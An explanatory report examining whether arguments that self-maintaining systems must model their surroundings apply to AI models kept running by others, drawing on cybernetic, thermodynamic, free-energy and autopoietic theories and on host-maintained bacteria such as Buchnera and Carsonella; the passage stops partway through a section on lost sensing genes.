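# Whether self-maintenance arguments for modelling apply to AI systems maintained by others

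## The question and the terms it needs

According to several arguments in cybernetics, theoretical biology and the philosophy of mind, a system that must maintain itself by taking in energy and repairing its own structure has to model its surroundings, because otherwise it could not find what it needs or avoid what would destroy it. The usual example is a bacterium, which starves and breaks down if it stops tracking the food around it.

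A trained AI system differs in that others maintain it. At rest, a language model is a file of numbers on a disk, and the file is equally safe there whether it holds a good or a bad model of the world. Companies supply the electricity, replace failed disks, copy the files and eventually delete them. The question is whether arguments about self-maintaining systems apply to such a system at all, or whether any pressure on it to model the world comes only from its training and from the people who decide which systems to keep.

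Self-maintenance here means the work a system does, using energy it obtains itself, to keep its own structure from decaying. A system is maintained by others when its energy, repair and copying come from outside it. *Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016), a comparison of two theories of mind, gives a simple chemical example. Reservoirs and pumps keep a vat in an unstable state, perhaps so that someone can watch what patterns form. The patterns disappear if the pumps stop, and nothing inside the vat runs the pumps.

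### Three possible answers

One answer is that the arguments do apply, because every living thing depends on something outside itself, and an AI system that depends on a data centre would differ from an organism only in degree. Hintze comes closest to this view in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), where he asks whether language models could count as alive. To the objection that they depend on machines and code they did not make, he replies that no organism is fully independent either. Humans need essential amino acids and, to reproduce, a mate, while viruses use the entire metabolism and copying machinery of a host. This answers anyone who requires complete independence, but it does not address modelling, which is not Hintze's subject. A person has to find food that contains those amino acids, and goes hungry if badly mistaken about where it is. Nobody has yet shown that the survival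 of a language model's file on a disk depends in a comparable way on what the model gets right.

The opposite answer is that the arguments do not apply to AI systems, because their premise is false of such systems. If so, the pressure towards a world model must come from the score a system was trained on, or from the choices of developers and users. AI systems could still have very good world models, but a need to survive would not explain them.

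A third possibility is that the arguments apply to a larger system that includes the AI system. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela point out that anyone who describes a machine M with a feedback loop running through its environment is really describing a larger machine M′ that includes the environment and the loop. Suppose M is a language model. Its answers attract subscribers, whose fees pay for the electricity that runs the model. This loop closes through a company. If anything here maintains itself, it is the company together with its data centres, and how much the model's accuracy matters to the company's survival depends on its business.

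### Systems that need upkeep

Self-maintenance arguments rest on the physical idea of a dissipative system, which keeps its order only while energy flows through it and leaves as heat. The chemist Ilya Prigogine developed the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1977) on his Nobel Prize gives the example of a layer of liquid heated from below. At a certain temperature, regular hexagonal cells of circulating liquid appear. They vanish when the heating stops, whereas a crystal can exist in isolation.

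On which side does a language model fall? Hintze thinks that under a thermodynamic definition of life language models are "not so different from organisms", since they need energy and training turns electricity into the order of a trained model. This seems half right. A chip at work does take in current and give off heat. But the order that training leaves behind outlasts the current: cut the power and the computation stops, while the file stays where it was. By the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' division, the stored file belongs with the crystal. (Disks do wear out, over years, and someone has to copy the file before then.)

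Dissipation alone also falls well short of self-maintenance. The cells in the heated liquid do nothing to keep the burner lit. Bickhard's standard example of a self-maintaining process is a candle flame, which keeps itself above the temperature of combustion, vaporises wax, and sets up a current of air that brings oxygen and carries waste away. But when the wax runs low, the flame cannot switch to another activity. A bacterium can change what it does. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, and when the sugar thins out, it tumbles and then swims again. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, meaning that the system switches between activities to keep maintaining itself when its conditions change.

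Maturana and Varela drew the line in another place, by asking what a machine produces. An autopoietic ("self-making") machine is a network of processes that produce components, where those components

- regenerate, through their interactions, the same network of processes that produced them, and
- mark the network off as a distinct unit in the space where the components exist.

A living cell is an example of an autopoietic machine. Its enzymes help make more enzymes and the membrane, which holds the enzymes together. An allopoietic machine produces something other than itself. Maturana and Varela's example is a car, whose parts come from processes independent of the car's operation.

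A language model looks allopoietic on this definition. It produces text, and its chips and parameters come from elsewhere. Hintze, however, says that language models "come close" because they already write code and training data that go into language models, even if they do not build their own boundary. But engineers decide whether to use that code and data, which go into a later model. Similarly, few people would say that a robot arm makes itself because it welds parts for other robot arms.

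In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace the history of the idea that living things continuously produce the conditions of their own existence. They complain that writers keep confusing this idea with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and dissipative structures. A thermostat, for example, has a feedback loop but doesn't produce any of its own parts.

The last term in this family is precariousness. A precarious system decays unless it acts. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that this kind of instability is part of what autopoiesis means, and several authors hold that purposes come from it. Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, use precariousness to make the case against computers. They study dusty plasmas, ionised gases in which charged grains of dust can form helical strings.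 The strings last only while ions stream past them and dissolve at once when the stream stops. A simulation of the same physics can be paused indefinitely and resume where it left off. Hinrichs and colleagues call this difference "philosophically decisive" because only the plasma has something to lose.

The laboratory plasmas in the paper's own example run on a voltage and a gas flow that the experimenters supply, as the paper concedes. So a system can be precarious and still be maintained by others, and showing that an AI system is precarious would not be enough to show that it maintains itself. Being able to pause a simulation also does not show how much information it contains or how accurate it is.

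How precarious something looks also depends on what one takes for granted. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate them with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid. A collision can destroy the glider, but the grid and the rule never wear out, because they are part of the game's definition. For Beer and Di Paolo, the types of fragility differ in which aspects of a system are hard-wired from the start and which emerge and so can fall apart without upkeep. Software requires the same care, because nearly everything a program runs on is hard-wired relative to the program but needs constant attention from its operator.

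### World models, and how a network gets one

In this report, a world model is information inside a system that one can use to predict the states of the system's surroundings or the effects of actions on them. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include a printed tide table, which lets a sailor predict the water level in a harbour.

Some of the people who did most to tie life to cognition would reject even this much. Maturana, in his essay in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, calls it untenable to say that genes or nervous systems represent the environment. He compares an organism to a pilot who lands in darkness on instruments. The pilot is puzzled when his friends congratulate him on a perfect landing, because he only kept some readings within limits. The landing exists only in his friends' description. Bickhard accepts representation, but thinks it consists in anticipating which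 interactions are possible, where the anticipation can turn out true or false, rather than in an inner structure that matches an outer one. So the step from "it maintains itself" to "it models its surroundings" is contested even for organisms. The broad definition has the advantage that we can check from outside whether a system meets it, by testing whether the system's internal state predicts anything about its surroundings.

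Any model that a neural network contains would be in its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, and in the activity they produce when it runs. Training sets the weights by adjusting them to raise or lower a score, called the training objective. For language models, the first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict each next word or piece of a word in a large amount of text. If it gave probability *p* to the piece that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the procedure shifts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of material, such as examples of good answers. Inference is the use of the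 finished network, usually with the weights fixed, so a wrong answer to a user doesn't change them unless developers later collect such answers and train on them.

### Having a model, being pushed towards one, and having a stake in it

Having a model, being under pressure to acquire one, and having a stake in its being right can occur separately, though people often confuse them. A system has a stake in its model being right when it would persist less well if the model were wrong.

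Having a model, being under pressure to acquire one, and having a stake in its accuracy are separate properties. A tide table has a model but no stake, since an error in it may wreck a ship but does not harm the table. A network at the very start of training is under heavy pressure to acquire a model but does not have one yet. A bacterium, if one allows that it models anything, has all three properties, which may be why arguments that start from organisms so easily move from one to another. For AI systems, these inferences fail. A language model's success at predicting the world does not show that it needs to predict it, and its lack of needs does not show that its predictions are empty.

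Many of the criteria in this field concern stakes. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on artificial life with language-model agents, is typical. It counts an agent as autonomous in the way living things are when the agent's actions help keep it in existence. This definition doesn't mention models, so connecting it to modelling takes a further argument.

Pressure can also come from two sources, physical decay and natural selection. Decay acts on an individual during its lifetime. It can make a good model necessary but cannot produce one, since a bacterium learns nothing from starving. Selection produces good models over generations, as cells that track sugar better leave more descendants. Decay and selection nearly always act together in wild organisms, so they are easy to mistake for one force.

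A training objective works without either. A bad prediction during training changes some weights a little, and the next prediction can be better without any system falling apart. In developer selection, developers, guided partly by users, choose which models to keep, release, copy, retrain or retire. It acts on whole models. Developers consider accuracy, cost, speed, safety and whether customers like the product, and these can conflict. Developer selection also differs from natural selection in where variation comes from. Hintze notes that copying a weight file gives an exact copy, so copying alone produces no variation to select from, and developers have to make the different versions themselves.

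With these distinctions in place, one can put the same questions to a bacterium, a chatbot or a company:

1. Who supplies the energy and the repair?
2. What decides whether the system persists?
3. Does the accuracy of its model affect that?

The answers depend on what "the system" means. A power cut ends a running program but leaves the file that stores its weights untouched. Overwriting that file ends that set of weights, but the product may continue under the same name with every weight changed. The answers also depend on what is being modelled. A language model may contain a lot of accurate information about rivers in France and none about the building that houses its servers. An argument from self-maintenance would give a reason for it to have information about the building, because its power comes from there.

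## A free-living bacterium and the arguments built on self-maintenance

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by turning several long filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. While all the motors turn the same way, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second before running again in a new, largely random direction.

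The cell compares how much of a nutrient, such as sugar, is around it now with how much there was moments ago. Its receptors respond at once to the nutrient's concentration, while slower chemical changes to the same receptors keep a record of the last few seconds. When the concentration has risen, the cell becomes less likely to tumble, so its runs towards food last longer than its runs away from it. Over many runs, the cell drifts towards food, although it can't steer.

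Self-maintenance arguments fit a free-living bacterium as well as they fit anything. The cell obtains its own energy, rebuilds its own proteins and membrane, and may starve if it misjudges whether sugar is increasing as it swims. It also has a world model in the broad sense, because someone who knew the chemical state of its receptors could predict whether the next stretch of water will hold more sugar. Six arguments bear on whether such a cell must contain this information, and whether its need to maintain itself is the reason. Their premises about maintenance differ a great deal.

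### Regulators as models

The oldest of these arguments comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem about regulators. Their examples include airport control towers, a hunter shooting at a pheasant and a cow keeping its blood warm.

In their set-up, events *S* occur in the system that needs regulating (aircraft arrive in certain positions), the regulator takes actions *R*, and the two together fix an outcome *Z*. The events have fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Conant and Ashby measure its success by the entropy of the outcomes,

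H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the simplest of the regulators that make H(Z) as small as possible follows a mapping h: S → R. In other words, it takes exactly one action in each situation.

The proof is short. Suppose that, in some situation, a best regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting a little probability to the action that leads to the likelier outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not the best. Every action that a best regulator takes in a given situation must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of these actions and drop the rest without changing that outcome.

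Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model because its actions correspond to events in the system under the mapping. They conclude that a brain, to the extent that it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that unnecessarily complicated regulators may do as well as the simplest ones without being models. Suppose a boiler reaches the same temperature at two different valve settings. A controller that flips a coin to choose between them does as well as any other, but nobody could work out its action from the state of the boiler. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem therefore proves less than the title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

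Other limits seem at least as serious. If one action is best in every situation, the mapping sends every situation to that action, and the resulting "model" contains no information. Low entropy also doesn't imply survival, since a bacterium that always starves has a perfectly predictable outcome and therefore an H(Z) of zero. Taken strictly, the theorem doesn't cover *E. coli*, because a best regulator randomises only when the choice does not affect the outcome. When sugar rises, the cell becomes less likely to tumble but still can, and running and tumbling take it to different places.

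The proof does not involve maintenance. A regulator can fail at its task and remain intact, as a control tower does when two aircraft collide. Survival comes up only in the remark about brains, as one of many things worth regulating.

Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent's state *x* fixes its action, the environment in state *y* responds by moving to a new state and producing a sensor reading, and the reading updates the agent's state. They then define:

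- The **good set** G, which contains the combinations (x, y) that count as acceptable.
- A **regulating set** R, which is a non-empty part of G that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.
- A **belief interpretation** ψ, which assigns to each agent state *x* a set ψ(x) of environment states, read as "the environment is in one of these".

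A belief interpretation has to update sensibly. Each environment state in ψ(x) responds to the agent's action, and the actual sensor reading rules out those that would have given a different reading. The remaining states must all be in the set that ψ assigns to the agent's new state. That set may be larger than necessary, since an agent may forget.

The theorem connects these definitions through the formula ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}. An agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, exactly when this ψ updates sensibly, includes at least one non-empty belief, and never allows an unacceptable state of the environment.

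An example is the thermostat that Virgo and colleagues mention, which keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. Suppose the temperature is always a whole number, and each minute it rises by one degree if the heater is on and falls by one degree if it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 or below, "warm" at 24 or above and "middle" in between. "Cold" switches the heater on, "warm" switches it off and "middle" changes nothing.

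The good set contains every combination with a temperature from 19 to 25. The largest regulating set is slightly smaller, because a room at 25 with the heater on will reach 26 a minute later, and a room at 19 with the heater off will fall to 18. This set therefore pairs "on" with 19 to 24 and "off" with 20 to 25. An observer can attribute these ranges to the thermostat as its beliefs, and the table shows that they update sensibly.

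| Heater and belief before | Sensor reading | Temperatures still possible | Heater and belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, 19–24 | cold | 20 | On, 19–24 |
| On, 19–24 | middle | 21–23 | On, 19–24 |
| On, 19–24 | warm | 24–25 | Off, 20–25 |
| Off, 20–25 | cold | 19–20 | On, 19–24 |
| Off, 20–25 | middle | 21–23 | Off, 20–25 |
| Off, 20–25 | warm | 24 | Off, 20–25 |

In every row, the belief that follows includes all the temperatures still possible. In the top row, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20 °C, but the thermostat has only two states and can't store that. Another observer might choose a smaller regulating set, containing only the combinations the thermostat cycles through once it has settled ("on" with 20–23 and "off" with 21–24). That observer would attribute narrower beliefs to the same device.

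The theorem holds whether a system regulates itself or something else. For the thermostat, the good set restricts the temperature of a room, while for *E. coli* it could restrict the cell's own store of energy. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might consist of all the states in which the system still exists. Self-maintenance would then be a special case of regulation, and the theorem would apply to it for the same reason it applies to thermostats.

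Because of this generality, an observer has to decide where the agent ends, what counts as good and which regulating set to use, so the "model" depends partly on the observer. The model may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which does its job with only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, who solves a case by ruling out suspects as clues come in.

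The theorem guarantees only that a successful regulator has some model, so one has to look at how it succeeds to find out how much it models. If the good set is "the file is intact", a language model's stored file on a well-run disk regulates itself successfully and has a trivial model of the data centre. The same would be true of a file of random numbers. *E. coli* does somewhat more modelling, since its success depends on internal states that keep changing with its surroundings.

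### The energy cost of useless memory

A different argument starts from physics. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) considers a system, perhaps a single molecule, that is driven by a changing signal while in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature T. In each time step, the signal first changes from x_t to x_{t+1} while the system stays in its state s_t. This changes the system's energy, so the signal does work on it. The system then relaxes towards equilibrium and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

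The system's state usually carries some information about the signal. Mutual information, written I[a; b], measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Still and colleagues use it to define

- memory, I_mem = I[s_t; x_t], which is information about the signal's present value, and
- predictive information, I_pred = I[s_t; x_{t+1}], which is information about its next value.

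Their main result is that the average work wasted while the signal changes equals

W_diss = kT (I_mem − I_pred),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the information is in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of these). They call the difference in brackets nostalgia: information about the present that is no help in predicting what comes next.

If a system perfectly copies a signal that is always either high or low, its memory holds one bit, or 0.69 nats. When the signal never changes, the copy predicts the next value perfectly and the system wastes nothing. When the signal flips half the time, the copy predicts nothing and the system wastes 0.69 kT per step. When it flips one time in ten, the waste is about 0.33 kT per step. Relaxation usually wastes more energy, so the total nostalgia over a sequence of steps is only a lower limit on the waste.

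The derivation assumes that

- the system's next state depends only on its current state and the current signal,
- the temperature is constant,
- the system starts in equilibrium, and
- the system has no influence on the signal.

*Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) identifies the further assumption that the system's free energy (roughly, its energy available for work) falls as the system relaxes.

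*E. coli* violates the assumption about influence, because its runs and tumbles determine which concentrations it meets next. The result applies more directly to a cell that an experimenter holds in place while varying the sugar in the water flowing past it. The result could perhaps be extended to a freely swimming cell, but the 2012 proof doesn't cover that case.

Still and colleagues conclude that any system that has a memory and works with the greatest possible efficiency must be predictive. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains that a system becomes efficient by forgetting whatever doesn't help it predict. But a stone that doesn't respond to the signal also avoids this waste, because it has no memory and so no nostalgia (stored information that doesn't help prediction). *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative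 adaptation* (2020) therefore overstates the result when it says that any sufficiently efficient system will have to encode a predictive representation of its environment. The argument needs a separate reason for the system to have a memory at all.

It also needs a reason for efficiency to matter, and self-maintenance isn't the only candidate. Still and colleagues point to competition between organisms. A motor protein that wastes less energy can haul a larger cargo, which may help the organism that carries it to outdo its rivals. This is an appeal to selection, and an owner who pays the electricity bill could select for efficiency too. (At the scale of molecules the amounts are small but not absurd, since kT is about 25 thousandths of an electronvolt at room temperature and splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 500.)

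### The scrambling test

The arguments so far don't ask whether a system's survival depends on the information it contains. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure this. They begin with viability, the degree to which a system still exists after some time τ, and define it as the negative entropy of the system's states at that time:

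V = Σ p(x_τ) log p(x_τ).

Staying alive requires low entropy because so few of the possible arrangements of matter are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert quote an estimate that only around 1 in 2^46,000,000 of the ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* cell makes a living one.

Next they break the link between system and environment. If p(x₀, y₀) is the probability of finding the system in state x₀ and the environment in state y₀ at the start, they replace it with p(x₀)p(y₀). The same systems and the same environments are present, in the same proportions, but now in random pairs. Both versions run forward under the same dynamics, and the value of the information is the difference

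ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

The scrambling test involves destroying the match between a system's internal state and its surroundings, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the system persists less well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call information semantic if it affects how well the system persists, which distinguishes it from mere correlation.

They give three examples. Rocks swapped between fields are in much the same condition a year later as they would have been anyway. Hurricanes moved to other patches of warm ocean under cool air are about as strong an hour later as they were before. But if birds that have hidden food are moved to unfamiliar forests, many more of them will die within a year, because they no longer know where the food is.

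The hurricane is a dissipative system but has almost no use for information. A system has a use for information only if it can do different things in different circumstances, as Bickhard's bacterium can and his candle flame can't, and fares worse when it does the wrong thing.

A small simulation shows that even a system that needs information to survive can have more than it needs. Food lies in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and eats as soon as it is within one place of it. The agent therefore has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information, but only about 1.37 count as semantic, because when the food is in any of the three central places, the agent can eat immediately and gains nothing from knowing which one. Scrambling everything the agent knows lowers its viability by about 22.1 bits.

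A swimming bacterium picks up information as it goes, so for this case Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a variant of the test that scrambles the flow of information from the environment and leaves the starting states alone. Imagine many cells in a pond, each responding to the sugar around some other cell. Their long runs would come at the wrong moments, and they would wander at random and find less food. (For a mutant that swims away from food the value of information is negative, so scrambling would help it.)

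In a well-stirred flask of broth, however, the same scrambling would do the cells almost no harm, because the sugar is evenly spread. So even for *E. coli*, which certainly maintains itself, this information matters only where food is unevenly spread.

The test's formula refers only to whether a system persists, regardless of who maintains it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert did develop the test with self-maintaining agents in mind, and they suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life. But their paper also includes an example of maintenance by others, an artificial pancreas that measures a patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The information that keeps the patient alive flows from the patient to the device. Similarly, a server can persist by sounding an alarm when a disk is failing, so that a technician replaces the disk.

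A system maintained by others could therefore pass or fail the scrambling test. Scrambling its information will shorten its existence if its keepers look after it only when it is right about the world, but not if they look after it regardless. We can use the test to find out which is true of a given system, but not to predict the result, because the test is a definition rather than a theorem about which systems must contain information.

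The results of this definition also depend on the measure of viability, timescale and system boundary that its user chooses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and reply that their own measure, negative entropy, can at least be applied to any physical system, and that pursuing almost any goal requires continuing to exist. Negative entropy is a rough measure, though. They note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so it might not register the change if one turned into the other. The definition also covers information in whatever form a system has it, and does not refer to internal models.

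### The free energy principle

The most ambitious of the arguments is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed first for brains and then for much else. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, attempts a theory of every "thing" that one can tell apart statistically from other things. In outline, as Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, present it, the reasoning goes like this:

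1. Divide the world into a thing's internal states, the external states, and a boundary between them known as a Markov blanket. The blanket contains sensory states and active states, through which outside and inside affect each other. Once the history of the blanket is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside.
2. For each history of the blanket, there is a most likely internal history and a probability distribution over external histories.
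3. Since these two go together, one can read the internal history as encoding a belief about what is outside.

Free energy measures how good this belief is. In standard notation, with η for the external states, b for the blanket states and q for the encoded belief,

F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − ln p(b).

D measures how far the encoded belief is from the correct one, and is never negative. The other term is large when the thing is in a state that is improbable for its kind. A thing that keeps to its usual states will therefore look as if it were lowering F, and so as if it were improving its beliefs and acting to avoid surprises.

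Friston and colleagues start by asking what properties a thing must have if it exists, meaning it has characteristic states or dynamics. They ask this without specifying what keeps the thing in existence. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes the principle as "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, a general way of describing motion rather than a falsifiable theory of how particular things behave.

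Anyone who wants to use the principle as a self-maintenance argument faces a dilemma. If it covers everything that persists and has a Markov blanket, it covers stones and servers, and it doesn't depend on self-maintenance. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) are sympathetic to the principle, but they accept in *The Problem of Meaning* that it also fits swinging pendulums and Watt governors, the devices with spinning weights that control the speed of steam engines. If the principle covers only systems that work to keep themselves alive, it does have a premise about self-maintenance, but it doesn't cover trained AI models.

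One of Friston's two responses to worries like this is to defend "as if" language. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a reply to the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, he explains that a "model" in this literature is always a generative model, meaning a probability distribution over sensations and their hidden causes. When he writes that a brain behaves as if it were making inferences, he means that two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. He compares this to astronomy, where treating the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity is enough to describe its path exactly, although landing there also requires knowing about the craters.

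This seems a fair defence of the description. But describing the moon as a sphere doesn't mean that it needs to behave like one, and another shape would do it no harm. Similarly, showing that a system can be described as making inferences doesn't show that it was under pressure to acquire a good model, or that a bad one would harm it.

His other answer is that there are different kinds of things. Friston and colleagues restrict the more mind-like descriptions to some of them, and draw three distinctions:

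- Active things have active states and inert things do not.
- Dissipative things are subject to random fluctuations and conservative things are not. (This is unrelated to Prigogine's use of "dissipative".)
- Strange things differ from ordinary ones in that their actions affect their internal states only through their senses. One can therefore describe them as inferring their own actions as well as the world, which gives them an appearance of agency.

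These distinctions probably exclude the stone, which looks inert, but not the server. A server's computations change what it sends over the network, so it seems to have active states. Friston's kinds depend on which states influence which others, so a thing could belong to the most sophisticated kind even if someone else supplied all its power and spare parts.

Kiverstein and colleagues similarly distinguish "mere" active inference, which is only a way of describing things like coupled pendulums, from adaptive active inference, in which a system selects actions according to the free energy it expects in future. Their example of the adaptive kind is a bacterium, simulated by Tschantz and colleagues, that learned to swim towards simulated food. In this example, adaptive inference occurs without self-maintenance, because the simulated cell has no real metabolism and runs on a computer that people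 maintain.

### Sense-making without models

The last argument derives from Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis. Enactivists, its present-day defenders, argue roughly that some exchanges with the environment help an organism's self-producing network continue, while others threaten to let it run down. They conclude that these exchanges can be good or bad for the organism itself, whatever an observer thinks.

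The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo uses the term adaptivity for an organism's ability to distinguish tendencies that take it towards the limits of its viability from those that take it away, and to turn the dangerous kind into the safe kind. Enactivists call the result sense-making, which means that the surroundings matter to the organism. Sugar, for example, counts as food and a poison as something to avoid.

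According to Kiverstein and colleagues, chemotaxis (swimming along chemical gradients) is the classic example of such biological norms. It may be a less tidy example than it looks. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, because they bind to its receptors. The receptors usually lead it to food because cells with such receptors left more descendants, so the explanation needs natural selection as well as self-maintenance.

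Many defenders of this argument reject talk of internal models, as Maturana did with his story of the pilot. Kiverstein and colleagues are more accommodating and want to use the free energy principle as a mathematical tool. But they too hold that a statistical correlation between an organism and its environment isn't enough to make anything meaningful to the organism. They also doubt that an agent could work out what is relevant by consulting an internal model, because anything the agent knows might turn out to be relevant.

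The conclusion of the autopoietic argument is therefore about having a stake rather than a model. Virgo and colleagues see a possible connection between their theorem and sense-making, but they have an observer supply the standard of success, whereas enactivists insist that it comes from the organism. Enactivists need self-maintenance for this, because without it the standard would have to come from elsewhere, such as a designer or a user.

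Even if enactivists are right that nothing can matter to a system that does not sustain itself, a language model could still have a world model. A tide table does not sustain itself either, but it models the tide well enough to predict it. Enactivists would probably respond that this sense of "model" is too broad to be of interest in a theory of mind. They may be right, but then they are disagreeing about what to call a model, not about whether the table can predict the tide.

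| Argument | What it concludes | Main assumptions | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The simplest of the best regulators takes one action in each situation | Fixed probabilities; success means low entropy of outcomes | Regulation only |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, possibly trivial ones | The observer chooses the good set and the regulating set | Regulation only |
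| Still and colleagues | Memory that does not help prediction wastes energy | Constant temperature; start in equilibrium; no influence on the signal | Neither: a memory, and a reason for efficiency to matter |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | Information is semantic if scrambling it changes how well the system persists | The observer chooses the measure of viability, the timescale and the boundary | Neither: persistence, whoever secures it |
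| Free energy principle, broad reading | One can describe persisting things as if they inferred their surroundings | A Markov blanket | Neither |
| Free energy principle, narrow reading | Organisms infer their surroundings in staying alive | A Markov blanket, and work by the system to stay within its limits | Self-maintenance |
| Autopoietic argument | The surroundings have significance for the organism | Processes that sustain one another and would otherwise run down; adaptivity | Self-maintenance |

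## Bacteria that live inside insects and are maintained by their hosts

*Buchnera aphidicola* is a bacterium that lives inside aphids, small insects that feed on plant sap. It shares a free-living ancestor with *E. coli*, but its lineage moved into aphids an estimated 80 to 200 million years ago and can no longer live anywhere else. Aphids have fed it, housed it and passed it from mother to offspring ever since. *Carsonella ruddii* lives in much the same way inside psyllids, another group of sap-feeding insects.

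These bacteria are a kind of natural experiment for testing the self-maintenance argument. If *E. coli* tracks its surroundings because it has to maintain itself, a relative that an insect maintains should have lost some of its ability to track its surroundings.

### Life inside a host cell

Sap is rich in sugar but poor in essential amino acids, the protein building blocks that animals can't make. *Buchnera* makes them for the aphid, and the aphid supplies sugar and other compounds that *Buchnera* can no longer make.

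*Evolution and ontogeny of bacteriocytes in insects* (Alarcón, Polo and colleagues, 2022) describes how this exchange happens in bacteriocytes, large insect cells about a tenth of a millimetre across that house the bacteria and protect them from the insect's immune system. When researchers put *Buchnera* into cultured fruit-fly cells, it did not survive the cells' immune defences. Hosts also limit the number of bacteria. In weevils, a small antimicrobial protein stops the bacteria inside the bacteriocytes from dividing.

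Nobody observed how *Buchnera* came to live inside aphids, but another bacterium found in aphids, *Serratia symbiotica*, gives an idea of the stages. *Snapshots of a shrinking partner* compares several strains. One still grows in the laboratory without an insect host and has lost few genes. Others have lost many more and carry large numbers of broken ones. The strains that have lost the most genes make some essential compounds jointly with *Buchnera*, which lives in the same aphids.

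Biologists call this loss over generations reductive evolution. *Inside Out* explains that once a host supplies enough of a compound, the bacterium's own genes for making it become redundant, so a mutation that breaks one does little harm. A bacterium isolated inside an insect also can't pick up a working copy of the gene from other bacteria. Similar losses may have occurred in the brains of domesticated animals and in computer programs that copy themselves using another program's code.

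### What is left of the genome

*Genomic analysis of the regulatory elements* (Brinza, Calevro and Charles, 2013) compares *Buchnera* from five aphid species, and *The frontier between cell and organelle* (Tamames, Gil and colleagues, 2007) examines one strain of *Carsonella* gene by gene. The table compares these genomes, and those of two other *Carsonella* strains, with that of *E. coli*.

| Bacterium | Genome size (base pairs, the "letters" of DNA) | Genes |
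|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 4.6 million | about 4,500 |
| *Buchnera* in the pea aphid | 641,000 | 574 for proteins |
| *Buchnera* in the aphid *Cinara cedri* | about 420,000 | 362 for proteins |
| *Carsonella* in the psyllid *Pachypsylla venusta* | 159,662 | 182 predicted |
| *Carsonella* in the potato psyllid | 173,802 | at least 188 for proteins |
| *Carsonella* in the Asian citrus psyllid | 174,014 | at least 188 for proteins |

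Published gene counts for *Carsonella* differ, partly because the strains differ and partly because researchers disagree about when a damaged gene should no longer be counted. The team that first sequenced it predicted 182 genes. Tamames and colleagues judged 20 of these to be remnants that probably no longer work, which leaves about 160. *RNA polymerases in strict endosymbiont bacteria with extreme genome reduction* (Rangel-Chávez, Galán-Vásquez and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of around 150. The last two strains in the table come from *Natural Selection Shapes Maintenance of Orthologous sRNAs in Divergent Host-Restricted Bacterial Genomes* (Thairu, Meduri and colleagues, 2021), which compared 188 proteins that both strains have.

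Tamames and colleagues doubt that their strain is a living organism, because it lacks many of the genes a cell needs to copy its DNA and build proteins. They suggest that it uses proteins the insect makes for its mitochondria, the structures that supply an animal cell with energy. If they are right, the host supplies much of the repair and copying as well as the food.

### The loss of sensing and control

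Many bacteria sense their surroundings through two-component systems. A sensor protein, the histidine kinase, detects a condition and signals a second protein, which often switches genes on or off. *E. coli* has 30 histidine kinases, while *Buchnera* has none.

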